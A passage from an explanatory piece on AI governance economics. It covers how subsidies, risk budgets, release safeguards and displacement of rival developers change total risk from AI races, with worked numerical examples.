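The small subsidy makes the careful developer safer, but the rival's response more than cancels the benefit. With the very large subsidy, the rival has little chance of winning and stops pushing for performance.

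Jensen and colleagues also try defining the safety-conscious developer as the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Under many assumptions, subsidising the *less* concerned developer is then better. A lead reduces that developer's temptation to cut corners, and its more careful rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

The four claims rest on numerical tests rather than mathematical proof. The model is too complex to solve by algebra, so the researchers calculated the outcome for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in every case. They also assume that the regulator can see how productive and how cautious each developer is, although a real developer would have a strong incentive to present itself as the cautious one.

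In the subsidy model, nothing stops a rival from cutting corners, but under a risk budget, a rival that doubled its intensity would have to halve its output. The warning therefore applies mainly to rivals that the regulator can't measure accurately or doesn't regulate at all, such as foreign developers. A moderately larger allowance for a careful domestic company could do harm by making these rivals hurry without making them give up. An advantage large enough to end the race would create a near-monopoly that the regulator would find very hard to suspend.

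### Safeguards that widen release

AI companies already use safeguards to reach more customers, without any formula from a regulator. In 2026 Anthropic released one model at two safeguard levels, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its cyber functions restricted. In November Anthropic decided to hold back some new models until better protection against misuse allows a general release.

A safeguard can greatly reduce the risk from each user while total risk rises. Suppose a company gives an unrestricted model to 1,000 approved customers. It then offers the public a version with safeguards that remove 99 per cent of the risk per user, and 10 million people sign up. If the two groups are equally likely to attempt misuse, the public version creates 100 times as much risk as the unrestricted one. Risk per user has fallen 100-fold but the number of users has grown 10,000-fold, so the pass-through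 is 2. The safeguards would have to remove 99.99 per cent of the risk per user for the public release to create no more risk than the release to approved customers.

The comparison is even less favourable if the company chose its approved customers well, because the public will include more people who want to do harm. But a safeguard that completely blocks a dangerous function could meet the 99.99 per cent standard, at least until someone found a way around it.

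Whether the safeguards increased or reduced risk also depends on what the company would have done without them. They made the public safer if the company would otherwise have released the unrestricted model to everyone, but they made a riskier release possible if it would have limited the model to a few approved customers. Outsiders usually can't tell which is true, and they can't calculate the pass-through without figures for the risk per user.

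### When growth displaces riskier rivals

The best defence of a high pass-through is that customers of a safer developer might otherwise use a more dangerous one. Suppose A expands, and a fraction *δ* of its extra output replaces output from a rival. Total risk changes by

extra output × (A's intensity − *δ* × rival's intensity)

so it falls only if *δ* is greater than A's intensity divided by the rival's. With intensities of 0.4 for A and 1.0 for C, at least 40 per cent of A's extra output has to come at C's expense. If A adds 25 units and C loses 15, total risk falls by 5 units. If C loses only 5, total risk rises by 5.

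The condition is easier to meet when A grows by becoming safer. If A halves its intensity and doubles its output, its own risk stays the same, so any output it takes from a rival reduces total risk. A developer with a pass-through of 1 or less therefore needs to displace very little rival output to justify its growth, provided its safety has really improved.

However, displacement does not reduce total risk among developers that share a fixed budget. If A takes customers from C, C can sell its spare allowances or use them for something riskier, and the total returns to 100 units. The defence works if A displaces rivals outside the budget, or if the regulator cancels the allowances C no longer needs.

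It also requires that the rival doesn't become more reckless. Suppose C's output falls from 40 to 25 units, but C cuts corners to win customers back and its intensity rises from 1.0 to 1.6. C then creates 40 units of risk, as before, and A's expansion has added to the total. In a fast-growing market, A's new customers may also be people who would not otherwise have used AI, in which case A's expansion doesn't displace any rival's output.

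Finally, taking a rival's customers does not necessarily slow its research. Redwood Research notes that advances spread between AI companies through products, new employees, conversations and hacking. A safer developer that uses its larger allowance to build stronger models could therefore help the rivals it was supposed to displace. The rushed developer in Redwood Research's model may still be right that falling behind a careless competitor would be worse than taking some risk itself. A regulator could check part of the defence by asking where a developer's new business came from, but it would be much harder to find out what rivals learned from the developer's models.
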